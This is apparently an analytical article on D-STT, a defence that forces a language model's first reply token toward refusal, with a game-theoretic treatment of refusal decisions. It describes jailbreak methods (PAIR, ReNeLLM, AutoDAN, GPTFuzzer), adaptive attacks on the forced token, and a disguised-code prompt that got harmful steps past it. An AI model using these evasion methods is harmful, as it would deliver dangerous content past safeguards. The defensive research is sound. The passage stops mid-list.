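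The forced token's influence should depend on not retraining the model. If a developer trained the model further to start every good answer and every refusal with "I", the model would learn that the word predicts neither. Forcing it should then have less effect, because the word would be as uninformative in training as it already is when every reply starts with it.

### The same token on two kinds of prompt

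The most striking result was for Vicuna, which Gu and colleagues tested with PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request. PAIR succeeded on 88% of prompts without a defence and on 6% with D-STT. Vicuna's refusal rate on the 250 safe but alarming-sounding questions of XSTest rose only from 34% to 36%.

Log-odds make the two changes easier to compare, because a change of a few percentage points means more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. The log-odds of refusal are

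ln [P(refusal) ÷ (1 − P(refusal))].

If every failed attack counts as a refusal, the figures are:

| Prompts given to Vicuna | Log-odds without D-STT | Log-odds with D-STT | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR attack: refusals rise from 12% to 94% | −1.99 | 2.75 | 4.74 |
| Safe XSTest questions: refusals rise from 34% to 36% | −0.66 | −0.58 | 0.09 |

The odds of refusal grew by a factor of about 115 on the disguised prompts and 1.09 on the safe ones. The program chose the first token by the same rule in both cases, so the difference must come from the prompts.

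The comparison is approximate because the two measures differ. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained none of the refusal phrases on a list, while Gu and colleagues don't state how they counted refusals on XSTest.

Average refusal rates also don't show whether forcing the token shifts the odds of refusal equally on every prompt. Suppose it adds 4.74 to the log-odds each time. If all the disguised prompts start at −1.99, their refusal rate rises from 12% to 94%, as observed. Now suppose that 34% of the safe questions start at +10, where refusal is almost certain, and the other 66% start at −10, where it is very rare. The same shift raises their overall refusal rate only from 34.0% to 34.3%. A uniform shift could therefore produce roughly the observed pattern if the attack left the model near the boundary between refusing and answering, while the safe questions were far from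 it. Alternatively, the token may shift the log-odds less on safe questions. The averages fit both explanations, and in both, the token's effect on the chance of refusal depends on the prompt.

The forced token carries no information about the prompt, yet it turned Vicuna's refusals into evidence of harm. Without D-STT, Vicuna refused 34% of the safe XSTest questions and 12% of the disguised harmful requests, so a refusal was evidence that a prompt was safe (a likelihood ratio for harm of 0.35). With D-STT, it refused 36% of the safe questions and 94% of the harmful requests, which raised the ratio to 2.6. The model must already have extracted information from the disguised prompts that had little effect on its replies until the token was forced.

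### Results on five models

Gu and colleagues tested D-STT against eight attacks, with 50 prompts for each. The table shows the average results over all eight, converted to log-odds as before.

| Model | Average attack success, no defence | With D-STT | Shift in log-odds of refusal | Safe XSTest questions refused, no defence | With D-STT | Shift in log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
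| Vicuna-7B | 78.5% | 8% | 3.7 | 34% | 36% | 0.09 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 11% | 1% | 2.5 | 41.2% | 42.4% | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.75% | 15% | 1.8 | 2% | 4% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 40.25% | 16.75% | 1.2 | 12% | 20.8% | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 16.5% | 0.9 | 9.2% | 11.6% | 0.26 |

D-STT reduced the average on every model, but it worked best on Vicuna. Vicuna and Llama-2 date from 2023 and the other three from 2024. On the newer models, the token had a smaller effect on attacks and a larger one on safe questions. For Gemma-2, the shift under attack was less than twice the shift on XSTest, compared with about 40 times for Vicuna. Small numbers exaggerate some of these differences. Qwen2.5's increase from 2% to 4% is only five questions, but Gemma-2's is 22 out of 250. All five models are small by 2026 standards, and their results may not carry over to current ones.

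The ReNeLLM attack rewords a harmful request and places it inside another task, such as finishing a story or a piece of code. With D-STT in place, it still succeeded on 46% of prompts for Vicuna, 44% for Llama-3.1, 40% for Gemma-2 and 38% for Qwen2.5. It never succeeded on the fifth model, Llama-2, even without a defence. The attack's inventors supplied the 50 prompts ready-made, so nobody had adapted them to D-STT.

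The attack success rates are imprecise because a reply containing anything on the list of refusal phrases counts as a refusal, even a harmful reply that includes "It's important to note". Gu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate how harmful each reply was, from 1 (harmless) to 5. GPTFuzzer, an attack that mutates prompt templates, had a 22% success rate against Gemma-2 with D-STT, and the replies had an average rating of 2.62. If every reply counted as a refusal had been harmless, the average could have been at most 0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × 5 = 1.88, so some of the supposed refusals must have contained harmful material.

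The same problem can also make D-STT look less effective than it is. Under AutoDAN, which evolves disguises with a genetic algorithm, the attack success rate on undefended Qwen2.5 was only 18%, but the average rating was 4.34. D-STT cut the average rating to 1.20, a much bigger improvement than the fall in the success rate from 18% to 0% suggests.

Self-Reminder, which adds a sentence to the prompt reminding the model not to produce harmful content, did better than D-STT on Llama-3.1. Its average attack success rate was 13%, against 16.5% for D-STT, and its average harm rating was 1.30, against 1.69. D-STT had the lower attack success rate on the other four models. The reminder is the same for every request, so it too has a likelihood ratio of 1. An operator can evidently make a model more cautious by adding uninformative text to the prompt or to the start of the reply.

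### Costs on ordinary requests

Gu and colleagues measured the quality of ordinary answers with Just-Eval, which scores replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. D-STT lowered the average score only a little, from 4.112 to 4.052 on Llama-2 (about 1.5%) and from 4.028 to 3.914 on Vicuna (about 3%). But Vicuna's helpfulness score fell almost 10%, from 4.207 to 3.800, while its accuracy score rose slightly. The average therefore understates the loss in helpfulness, which is probably the quality users care about most.

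D-STT lowered coding performance more. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems scored by running the model's code, Qwen2.5 solved 118 problems (71.95%) without D-STT and 104 (63.41%) with it. Many good answers start directly with code, but a reply that begins with "I" needs at least a few words of English first. Those words may affect the code that follows or make it harder for the test program to extract.

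D-STT has smaller drawbacks than many other defences. AED, which adjusts token probabilities throughout the reply, stopped ReNeLLM completely on Vicuna but cut the Just-Eval average to 2.059 and took more than five times as long per token. SafeDecoding, which mixes in the predictions of a specially trained safety model for the first two tokens, scored 3.658. D-STT preserves usefulness well by this measure, but it protects less against the hardest attack.

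### Forcing more than one token

A longer forced opening leaves the model with less choice. Gu and colleagues tested versions of D-STT on Llama-2 that force the first two or four tokens of a typical refusal:

| Forced opening | Loss on Just-Eval | Average harm rating compared with one token |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 1.46% | – |
| Two tokens | 11.13% | the same |
| Four tokens | 23.50% | 3.13% better |

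The second token causes much of the damage. Under ordinary D-STT, the model can still distinguish between requests by following "I" with "can" or "cannot". Forcing "I cannot" removes that choice by giving every reply the same second token too. A model that has written "I cannot" in reply to a question about wrapping a present has to either refuse or find an awkward way back to an answer. The longer opening made Llama-2 little or no safer, probably because one token had already reduced the average attack success rate to 1%.

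Forcing most of a sentence has large effects even on a model without safety training. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used this method as a comparison for AlignBeam, a defence in which a small safety-trained model influences the first few tokens of another model's reply. They started each reply from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with "I cannot comply with that request because", then searched the replies for refusal phrases.

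| Prompts | Refusals without the forced fragment | With it | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful) | 17.5% | 97.7% | 5.3 |
| HarmBench, requests with added context (harmful) | 8.1% | 85.5% | 4.2 |
| HarmBench, standard requests (harmful) | 15.0% | 82.0% | 3.3 |
| Sorry-Bench (harmful) | 10.9% | 63.0% | 2.6 |
| JailbreakBench (benign) | 10.0% | 29.0% | 1.3 |
| OR-Bench-Hard (benign) | 11.0% | 23.7% | 0.9 |

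Like D-STT's token, the fragment is the same for every prompt and has a much larger effect on harmful prompts than on benign ones. But the benign shifts are 10 to 15 times as large as the one for D-STT on Vicuna. They are closer to the shift for Gemma-2, which was 0.66 for refusals on XSTest. The models and questions differ, so the figures only suggest that a firmer opening leads to more refusals of benign prompts.

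The defence may make replies to harmless questions worse than the table indicates. "I cannot" is one of the phrases on the list, so Chawla and colleagues must have left the forced fragment out of the count. Otherwise every reply would have counted as a refusal. If an operator shows users the whole reply, everyone who asks a harmless question first reads that the model cannot comply.

The gains on harmful prompts look somewhat smaller when a classifier judges the content. Before the intervention, the classifier rated 52.5% of the base model's AdvBench replies as safe, though only 17.5% contained a refusal phrase, because the model often rambled incoherently. With the forced fragment, the classifier rated 99.0% as safe.

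A refusal opening can have much less influence on a model that hasn't learned to continue it as a refusal. When Chawla and colleagues used AlignBeam to guide the first six tokens of replies from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model, it sometimes opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Its training had never shown it what should follow "I cannot help with that". They had to guide the first 20 tokens to make this much less common.

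### A safety state or a change of wording

Gu and colleagues claim that the tokens "causally activate the model's internal safety state". On this view, safety training built a mechanism for refusing, and the word "I" switches it on. A more modest explanation is that "I" makes a refusal more likely and the compliant opening the attacker wanted less likely, just as the first word of any ordinary text affects what follows.

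Their main evidence is a control in which the program forces "Hi" instead. They chose it as a neutral word that could come before either a refusal or an answer. The results under the PAIR attack were:

| First token | Attack success, Vicuna | Average harm rating, Vicuna | Attack success, Llama-2 | Average harm rating, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own choice | 88% | 4.64 | 18% | 1.28 |
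| "Hi" | 46% | 3.46 | 18% | 1.12 |
| Drawn from P_safety | 6% | 1.34 | 0% | 1.00 |

Forcing replies to start with "Hi", a word with no special connection to refusing, reduced attack success on Vicuna by 42 percentage points, about half of D-STT's 82-point reduction. Much of D-STT's benefit on Vicuna therefore came from preventing the opening that the attack had prepared. Measured by harm ratings, "Hi" achieved about a third of D-STT's reduction. On Llama-2, "Hi" left the success rate unchanged, so all of D-STT's benefit there depended on the choice of word.

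The control shows that some words work better than others, but both explanations predict that. In ordinary English, "cannot" is far more likely after "I" than after "Hi". A friendly greeting might also make a helpful answer more likely, in which case "Hi" isn't neutral. The experiment can't show how unusual "I" is, because it used only one alternative word and one attack. "The" and "In" would also be useful controls, since many ordinary answers begin with them.

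In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a safety-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B with its base version to find the 50 tokens whose probability in refusals had increased the most with safety training. "I" came first, and the list also included "cannot", "provide" and "assistant". In one condition, they added 5 to these tokens' scores throughout each reply, which multiplies each token's odds relative to any token outside the list by about 148. In another, they banned the tokens. They also made the same changes to random tokens, a control that D-STT's evaluation lacks.

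| Change at every step of the reply | Attack success, 50 safety tokens | Attack success, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| raise their scores | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| ban them | 41.5% | 34.0% |

The random tokens had little effect, so disturbing the reply isn't enough to explain the improvement. But raising the scores of "I" and "cannot" at every step could make the model write a refusal word by word, without activating any internal mechanism. Wang and colleagues conclude from the ban that safety depends strongly on these few tokens. The figures support a weaker conclusion, because the ban only lowered the share of attacks that failed from 66.5% to 58.5%. Even with the tokens banned, the model usually refused in other words or failed to produce anything harmful.

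Base models are a sharper test because they have had no safety training that could build a refusal mechanism. Qi and colleagues had already reduced harmful replies from two base models by forcing openings such as "I cannot", and Chawla and colleagues did the same for a third with the forced fragment in their experiment. Ordinary language learning can therefore produce this kind of effect. None of these experiments forced "I" alone, which constrains the rest of the sentence much less than "I cannot" does. Forcing "I" on a model before and after safety training would show how much of D-STT's effect the training adds.

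Measurements inside models lend some support to the idea of a refusal state. *J-Anchor* (2026) studies attacks in which the user supplies a compliant start to the reply. As the model reads this opening, its internal signals for refusal weaken, but its signals for harmfulness remain detectable. An opening can therefore change a model's tendency to refuse without erasing its assessment of the request. If a refusal opening has the opposite effect, this would explain how an uninformative token can bring out a judgement the model has already made. The state may depend on more than one word, though, since *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) finds that refusal depends on an early stretch of several tokens.

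A single "I" therefore seems to influence whether the model refuses while the outcome is still open, but not to determine it. The choice of word matters, and in safety-trained models it may well affect an internal refusal signal. But the evidence doesn't establish that "I" does anything beyond making a refusal easier to continue.

### Attackers who know about the forced token

Most attacks in the main tests were designed for models that generate their own first token. An attacker who knows every reply begins with "I" can try to influence the second token rather than make the reply begin with "Sure". Gu and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind.

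The simpler attack adds an instruction not to use the words that usually come second in a refusal. D-STT reduced its success rate on Vicuna from 32% to 0%. On Llama-2 the rate was 0% even without D-STT, so that test provides no evidence about the defence. Even on Vicuna the attack was weak compared with PAIR, which succeeded on 88% of prompts without a defence. The instruction also can't stop the model from using the forbidden words and refusing in the usual way.

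In the other, more demanding test, a search program looks for a string of characters to add to the request, as in the standard attack, but aims for a compliant reply that begins with "I". Gu and colleagues report much less success than when the target begins with "Sure", and suggest that "Sure" is much better at overriding a model's safeguards. This is plausible, since "Sure" already expresses agreement, while a reply that begins with "I" could still turn into a refusal.

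The test used only 20 prompts, with strings transferred from a single model. Even if an attack fails on all 20 prompts, its true success rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Strings found on one model also often fail on others for reasons unrelated to a defence. In the main tests, strings made for Llama-2 never succeeded against Gemma-2 or Llama-3.1, even without a defence. A stronger test would run a new search against each defended model, or use a second language model to keep rewriting the request in response to the defended model's replies.

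Gu and colleagues acknowledge that D-STT relies on shallow safety alignment. They argue that attacks aimed further into a reply are harder to construct, because the search has to make a longer sequence of tokens likely. That may hold for searches over strings of characters, but the ready-made ReNeLLM prompts need no such search and already succeeded around 40% of the time on four models.

In one of these failures, the attack succeeded without changing the forced token. The prompt presented a harmful request to Vicuna as an unfinished piece of code and asked for a more detailed version. D-STT forced the reply to begin with "I", but Vicuna continued with "have enhanced the code" and then supplied the harmful steps. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the task's rigid format taking priority over the model's safety training.

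The failure depends on the same property that makes D-STT usable, which is that the model still responds to the prompt after the forced word. This lets "I" begin a helpful answer about wrapping a present, but also a helpful answer to a harmful request disguised as routine editing. Forcing "I cannot" would make the harmful answer less likely, but it would also affect everyone who really wants help with their code. Gu and colleagues suggest keeping the single token and monitoring the later part of the reply in tasks with a strict format.

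## A user who can write any prompt: the cheap-talk prediction

D-STT fixes the first word of the reply, but the user still writes the whole prompt. A harmful user can copy the wording of a benign one with almost no effort, which makes the prompt game close to cheap talk. Cheap-talk theory predicts how much a receiver can learn when the sender can send any message without effort or penalty and the two sides have different goals. In the simplest version of the refusal game, the prompt gives no information that should change the model's decision.

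### What a biased adviser can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants a somewhat different decision. A lecture in a 2025 game-theory course from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple case. An adviser knows a number t, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It might stand for how much a government ought to spend on a programme. The adviser sends a message, and the decision-maker then picks a number y. Their payoffs are

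decision-maker: −(y − t)²

adviser: −(y − t − b)²

The decision-maker wants y to equal t. The adviser wants y to exceed t by a fixed amount b, called the bias, which both of them know.

Complete honesty can't be an equilibrium, because if the decision-maker believed every report, an adviser who saw t would report t + b and get the decision the adviser wanted. There is always what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the adviser sends the same message whatever t is, and the decision-maker ignores it and picks ½.

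Some equilibria lie in between. With b = 0.1, the adviser can send "low" when t is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The decision-maker picks the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees t = 0.3 would like a decision of 0.4, which is equally far from both. The adviser prefers 0.15 when t is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so the messages are honest even though nobody can check them. A dividing line at ½ would fail because the decisions would then be 0.25 and 0.75. An adviser who saw 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, and would falsely send "high".

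With more ranges, each one has to be longer than the one below it by 4b, and k ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if

b < 1 ÷ (2k(k − 1)).

An equilibrium with two ranges requires a bias below 1/4, one with three requires a bias below 1/12, and one with four requires a bias below 1/24. If the bias is 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium.

Crawford and Sobel proved under much broader assumptions that every equilibrium has this form, in which the sender reveals only which range the state is in. They also gave conditions under which the equilibrium with the most ranges is the best one for both sides, judged before the sender learns the state. In the example with b = 0.1, moving from babbling to two ranges cuts the decision-maker's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031, and the adviser's from 0.093 to 0.041. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors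 in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one.)

These messages work because the decision the adviser wants depends on t. An adviser who sees a very low t doesn't want a decision of 0.65. The lecture contrasts this with a firm that asks job applicants whether they are good workers. Good and bad applicants all want the job, so they all say yes, and the firm learns nothing. A user who wants an answer from a language model is much more like the applicant than the adviser.

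### Solving the refusal game

Let p be the share of prompts that are harmful. An answer is worth 1 to either type of user, and a refusal is worth 0. For the operator, answering a benign request is worth 1, answering a harmful one costs 20, and refusing is worth 0. If q is the chance that a particular prompt is harmful, the expected value of answering it is

(1 − q) − 20q = 1 − 21q,

so the model should answer only if q is below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

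Let c(x) be the chance that the model answers prompt x. If one prompt has a higher c than another, both types of user send it and nobody sends the other. In equilibrium, every prompt that anyone sends therefore has the same chance of an answer.

If p is below 1/21, at least one prompt in use has a q below 1/21, because q averages to p across the prompts that users send. The model always answers that prompt. Every other prompt in use must have the same chance of an answer, so the model answers them all. If p is above 1/21, the same reasoning shows that the model refuses them all, so the decision depends only on how common harmful requests are.

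The wording of harmful and benign prompts could still differ slightly in equilibrium, though the types pool in every respect that affects the model's decision. For instance, harmful users might favour a particular greeting, as long as the chance of harm given that greeting stayed below 1/21. If the chance rose above 1/21, the model would start refusing prompts with the greeting, and harmful users would stop using it.

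If 1% of 10,000 prompts are harmful, answering everything yields 9,900 − 2,000 = 7,900. An operator who knew each user's type would get 9,900. If 10% are harmful, answering everything would yield 9,000 − 20,000 = −11,000, so the model refuses everything and the operator gets 0. Nine thousand benign users then go without an answer because of the other thousand. Explaining themselves doesn't help, because a harmful user can copy any explanation they give.

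Just below 1/21 all users get an answer, and just above it none do, although the operator's payoff passes smoothly through zero. Pawlick and Zhu find a similar jump in their game of real computers and decoys. As the share of decoys rises from 40% to 41%, the attacker goes from always attacking to always withdrawing. The network defender's payoff improves sharply, while the attacker's hardly changes.

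A sender who wants the same thing in every state can sometimes still convey information. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) analyses such senders in general. For example, a broker who earns the same commission on shares and bonds has no reason to lie about which suits a client. If shares paid more, the broker would have to make the recommendation of shares less convincing for clients to keep believing it.

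Lipnowski and Ravid calculate the most a sender can gain by plotting the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief, then finding the lowest curve that never rises after falling and stays on or above the plot. In the refusal game, the user's payoff only falls as the model's estimate of harm rises, so the curve is identical to the plot and users as a group gain nothing from free messages. This would still hold if the model could also give partial answers, as long as a higher chance of harm never led to more help.

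### A limit on any token computed from the prompt

The first token of a reply is the model's choice, but the model computes it from what the user wrote. Let T be the type, X the prompt and Y the token. Once the prompt is given, the type has no further effect on the token:

P(y | x, harmful) = P(y | x, benign) = P(y | x).

Random decoding doesn't alter this, because the random draw has no access to the user's purpose.

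The mutual information I(T; X) is the average number of bits by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about T. The information in the prompt and token together can be split in two ways:

I(T; X, Y) = I(T; X) + I(T; Y | X)

I(T; X, Y) = I(T; Y) + I(T; X | Y)

In the first line, I(T; Y | X) is zero, because the token reveals nothing more about the type to someone who already has the prompt. In the second, I(T; X | Y) can't be negative. Therefore

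I(T; Y) ≤ I(T; X).

By the data-processing inequality, a token that a model computes from a prompt cannot carry more information about the user's type than the prompt does.

A similar limit applies to the likelihood ratio of each token. If benign users send every prompt at least occasionally, then

P(y | harmful) ÷ P(y | benign) = Σ w(x) × [P(x | harmful) ÷ P(x | benign)],

with weights w(x) = P(y | x) P(x | benign) ÷ P(y | benign) that add up to one. The token's ratio is an average of the prompts' ratios, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If harmful and benign users send each prompt equally often, all the prompts have a ratio of 1, and so does every possible token.

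Suppose 40 of the 100 harmful prompts openly ask for a poison, while the other 60 use the same words as 1,940 benign chemistry questions. A perfect token could pick out the 40. For each of the other 2,000 prompts, the best possible estimate of the chance of harm is 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3%, and the model should answer them all. A larger model or a better-chosen token wouldn't help, because the difference between these users isn't in the text.

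The same limit holds for a model's internal states and for a separate filter that reads only the prompt. An operator can exceed it only by using information from outside the prompt, such as the account's history. But the inequality gives only an upper bound, and a model's replies can fall far below it, as Vicuna's did on disguised prompts without D-STT.

### Adding a detector

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector to the cheap-talk game. The sender has one of two types and sends one of two messages, which either matches the type or misrepresents it. For refusals, this means a harmful user can send a prompt that looks harmful or one that looks benign. The detector raises an alarm on a share h of the misleading messages (the hit rate) and on a share f of the honest ones (the false-alarm rate). The receiver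 sees the message and whether there was an alarm. If h equals f, the alarm is unrelated to whether the message is honest, and the game reduces to ordinary cheap talk. If h is 1 and f is 0, the alarm identifies every misleading message without error.

Even with a detector, the game has no separating equilibrium. Suppose that benign users always sent benign-looking prompts and harmful users always sent harmful-looking ones. A benign-looking prompt would then settle the type, and the model would have to treat any alarm after it as false. A harmful user could switch to a benign-looking prompt and get an answer every time. (Pawlick and colleagues rule out separation more directly, because in their game both types of sender want the receiver to guess wrong.)

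Pooling equilibria exist for some values of the prior and not for others. Applying their formulas to a detector with h = 90% and f = 5%, and to the payoffs of 1 and −20, gives five ranges:

| Share of harmful senders | Pooling equilibria | Receiver's response under pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.28% | on either message | always answers |
| 0.28% to 0.52% | only on the harmful-looking message | always answers |
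| 0.52% to 32% | none | – |
| 32% to 47% | only on the benign-looking message | always refuses |
| Above 47% | on either message | always refuses |

When one type of sender is common enough, the receiver ignores the alarm. When the types are more evenly mixed, the receiver's decision depends on the alarm, so one type can always do better by switching to the other message. The only equilibria in that case are partly separating, with both sides choosing partly at random.

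The middle range includes the 1% case, but this result doesn't apply to refusals. Pawlick and colleagues assume that every sender wants to mislead the receiver. This is reasonable for their example, in which a network defender wants attackers to waste effort on decoys and leave real computers alone. Benign users don't want to look harmful, yet at 1% the equilibrium formula has them send the harmful-looking message 99% of the time.

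If benign users want an answer instead, pooling comes back. Suppose that everyone sends benign-looking prompts and that the model would refuse a harmful-looking one. Neither type can gain by switching, whatever the prior. The detector doesn't make the prompts any more honest, but it can change what the model does with them. The model should refuse after an alarm if

[p ÷ (1 − p)] × (h ÷ f) > 1/20,

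which works out at p above 0.28%. It should refuse even without an alarm if

[p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − h) ÷ (1 − f)] > 1/20,

which requires p above 32%. The table gives the operator's payoff per 10,000 prompts.

| Share harmful | Chance of harm after an alarm | Chance of harm without one | Best policy | Payoff without a detector | Payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% | answer everything | 9,790 | 9,790 |
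| 1% | 15.4% | 0.1% | refuse after an alarm | 7,900 | 9,205 |
| 10% | 66.7% | 1.2% | refuse after an alarm | 0 | 6,550 |
| 40% | 92.3% | 6.6% | refuse everything | 0 | 0 |

In the 1% case, 100 of the 10,000 prompts are harmful and 9,900 are benign. The detector raises an alarm on 90 of the harmful prompts and 495 of the benign ones, so a prompt that raises an alarm has a 90 ÷ 585, or 15.4%, chance of being harmful. About five out of six alarms are false, but refusing is still right because a harmful answer does so much damage. A prompt that raises no alarm has a 10 ÷ 9,415, or 0.1%, chance of being harmful.

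In the 10% case, harmful users also benefit from the detector. Without it the model refuses everyone, and with it 10% of the harmful users get an answer. Pawlick and colleagues report a similar result in the decoy game when 10% of the computers are decoys. An attacker with a poor detector always attacks, but one with a good detector sometimes holds back, so the defender, who is the deceiver, prefers the attacker to have a good detector.

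### When users can change the hit rate

All of this assumes that h and f are fixed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019) state this assumption in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, writing that neither the sender nor the receiver controls how likely the evidence is. The detector also responds to the sender's type, not just the message, as if it had some information about the user's purpose. This can be realistic in other settings, such as when an attacker notices that all the traffic to a supposedly busy computer comes from a single automated source.

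A filter that reads only the prompt has no such view. Its hit rate depends on how harmful users write, and they can lower it by disguising their prompts. Suppose disguise cuts the hit rate from 90% to 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. The filter then raises an alarm on 5 of the 100 harmful prompts and 495 of the 9,900 benign ones. The chance of harm is 1% with or without an alarm, the same as the base rate. A model that still refused after alarms would score 9,405 − 1,900 = 7,505, which is worse than the 7,900 it would get by ignoring them.

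The alarm stops being useful in practice well before its likelihood ratio falls to 1, where it would carry no information. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the odds must reach 1 to 20 to justify a refusal. That requires a likelihood ratio of at least 99 ÷ 20, or 4.95. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the hit rate must be at least about 25%.

A receiver can do much better if the sender can't influence the evidence. In the partly separating equilibria that Pawlick and colleagues derive, the receiver randomises so that a sender's chance of each response depends on its type but not on its message. With their formulas and the 90% and 5% rates, the receiver refuses harmful senders 90.5% of the time and benign ones 9.5% of the time, whatever they write. The decision is therefore informative about the type, but all of that information comes from the detector's access to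 the type, which a token computed from the prompt doesn't have.

### Prompts also specify the task

A prompt isn't pure cheap talk, because it determines what the user gets. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison could pose as a baker and ask for a bread recipe, but they would only get a bread recipe. The pure game assumes that every answer has the same value to the user, and this assumption forces complete pooling.

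Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 prompts are on topics of no use to a harmful user. The other 2,000 are about chemistry, and 100 of these are harmful. A chemistry prompt then has a 5% chance of being harmful, just over the threshold. The model should refuse all the chemistry prompts and answer the rest, for a payoff of 8,000, compared with 7,900 for answering everything. If there were 3,000 chemistry prompts and still only 100 harmful ones, the chance of harm would be 3.3%, and the model should answer them all.

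The topics work rather like the ranges in Crawford and Sobel's game. Users reveal the topic honestly because they want an answer on it, but within a topic harmful users can imitate benign ones. A refusal opening can therefore remain informative about the topic even when disguise has removed all other information. In the first example, "I cannot" would appear on all 100 harmful prompts and, as a false alarm, on all 1,900 prompts from benign chemists, out of 9,900 benign prompts in total. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.2.

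Disguise also has limits within a topic, because a harmful user may need details that few benign users ask for. Removing those details from the prompt could remove them from the answer too. How much the user loses this way is a separate question from whether changing the words takes any effort.

The figures from real models also show that complete pooling poorly describes the prompts researchers usually test. Llama-3-8B's "I" was at least 3.7 times as likely on harmful requests as on harmless ones, which would be impossible if the two kinds of prompt were the same. Those harmful requests came from public collections, where many requests are blunt. Presumably some real users are equally blunt, because they don't expect a refusal or don't know how to avoid one.

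An alarm can still be useful when some users are blunt and others are careful. Suppose the hit rate is 90% for blunt harmful prompts and 5% for disguised ones. If half the harmful prompts are blunt, the overall hit rate is 47.5%, and an alarm raises the chance of harm from 1% to 8.8%. Refusing after an alarm remains worthwhile as long as at least about 23% of the harmful prompts are blunt. But nearly all the benefit comes from stopping the blunt users. If the careful ones are also more likely to act on what they learn, an alarm with a good average hit rate could still miss most of the users who are likely to cause harm.

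### Players who don't compute equilibria

A real user doesn't know how likely a model is to answer each possible prompt and has to find out by trying. The theory describes where this trial and error would lead, but not how long it would take.

Babichenko and colleagues mention experiments in which two programs played a cheap-talk game with payoffs like the adviser's and learned from rewards. The programs settled on the equilibrium that was best for both, but both kept learning, unlike a model with fixed weights.

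Another difficulty is that cheap-talk games often have several equilibria. An adviser with a bias of 0.05 could babble or use two or three ranges. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, notes that the standard methods for ruling out implausible equilibria do not work in these games, and proposes a new one that sometimes does. The choice of equilibrium matters little for the pure refusal game, where all equilibria lead to the same decision unless the prior is exactly 1/21.

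### A policy fixed in advance

A language model's policy is largely in place before anyone writes a prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual way to analyse such situations, a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts first and a follower sees the action and responds. Security researchers often make the defender the leader, because the worst case for a defender is an attacker who has studied the defence. In the prompt game, the receiver therefore makes the commitment, whereas with a forced token the operator commits as a sender.

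In the pure refusal game, commitment doesn't help the operator at all. Whatever policy the operator announces, both types of user will choose a prompt with the highest chance of an answer. If that chance is C, the operator's average payoff per prompt is

C × (1 − 21p).

The best choice is C = 1 if p is below 1/21 and C = 0 if it is above, which is what the model would do without commitment. A policy that treats some prompts more strictly than others makes no difference, because nobody sends the prompts it treats strictly.

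Committing to a fixed policy does change what an attacker has to do. In the equilibrium analysis, a harmful user needs a prompt that the model still answers after taking into account who sends it. Against a fixed policy, the user needs only a prompt that gets the answer, and that prompt will keep working until the operator changes something. A filter's average catch rate then matters less than whether any disguise gets past it. If a filter catches 90% of disguises and a user makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The chance is higher if the user learns from each refusal, and lower if the service notices the repeated attempts and blocks the account.

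Experiments confirm the advantage of responding to a fixed defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tailored attacks to 12 recent defences and bypassed them all. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

Commitment can also help the operator when disguising a request takes some effort. Suppose harmful users abandon a wording because the model always refuses it. A Bayesian receiver would infer that only benign users still used the wording and would start answering it, which would bring the harmful users back. A model with a fixed policy keeps refusing, which can deter harmful users, but it also refuses benign users who favour that wording for as long as the policy lasts.

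Any analysis of commitment therefore has to count benign users. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a conversation in which a language model commits to a response in each round, and an attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. A model that declines a role-play request but offers a safer tip may give the attacker material for a follow-up that succeeds, a risk that analyzing a single exchange would miss. But the defender loses 1 for a successful attack and gets 0 for every other outcome, whether the model has helped someone or blocked them, so a model that refuses every prompt gets a perfect score. Under the payoffs of 1 and −20, with 1% harmful prompts, the same policy would give up the 7,900 points the operator could have earned by answering everyone.

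## Tokens trained to announce a refusal

The word "I" became a sign of refusal as a side effect of training, and it also begins many ordinary answers. A developer can instead reserve a token to signal refusal. Jain and colleagues proposed these "refusal tokens" in December 2024, and Kainan and Zychlinski summarise the method. The developer adds a token to the start of every reply in the training data, [refuse] if the reply declines the request and [respond] if it answers. The model learns to begin each reply with one of the two.

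Jain and colleagues thus designed their tokens to separate refusals from other responses. Neither token has any other use, so nothing in ordinary text would lead the model to start a bread recipe with [refuse]. Natural refusal openings also differ between models, so researchers have to list them for each one. Epifantsev and colleagues, for instance, had to count "As" along with "I" for Qwen but not for Llama.

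When a user sends a prompt, the procedure has three steps:

1. The model reads the prompt and computes P([refuse] | prompt).
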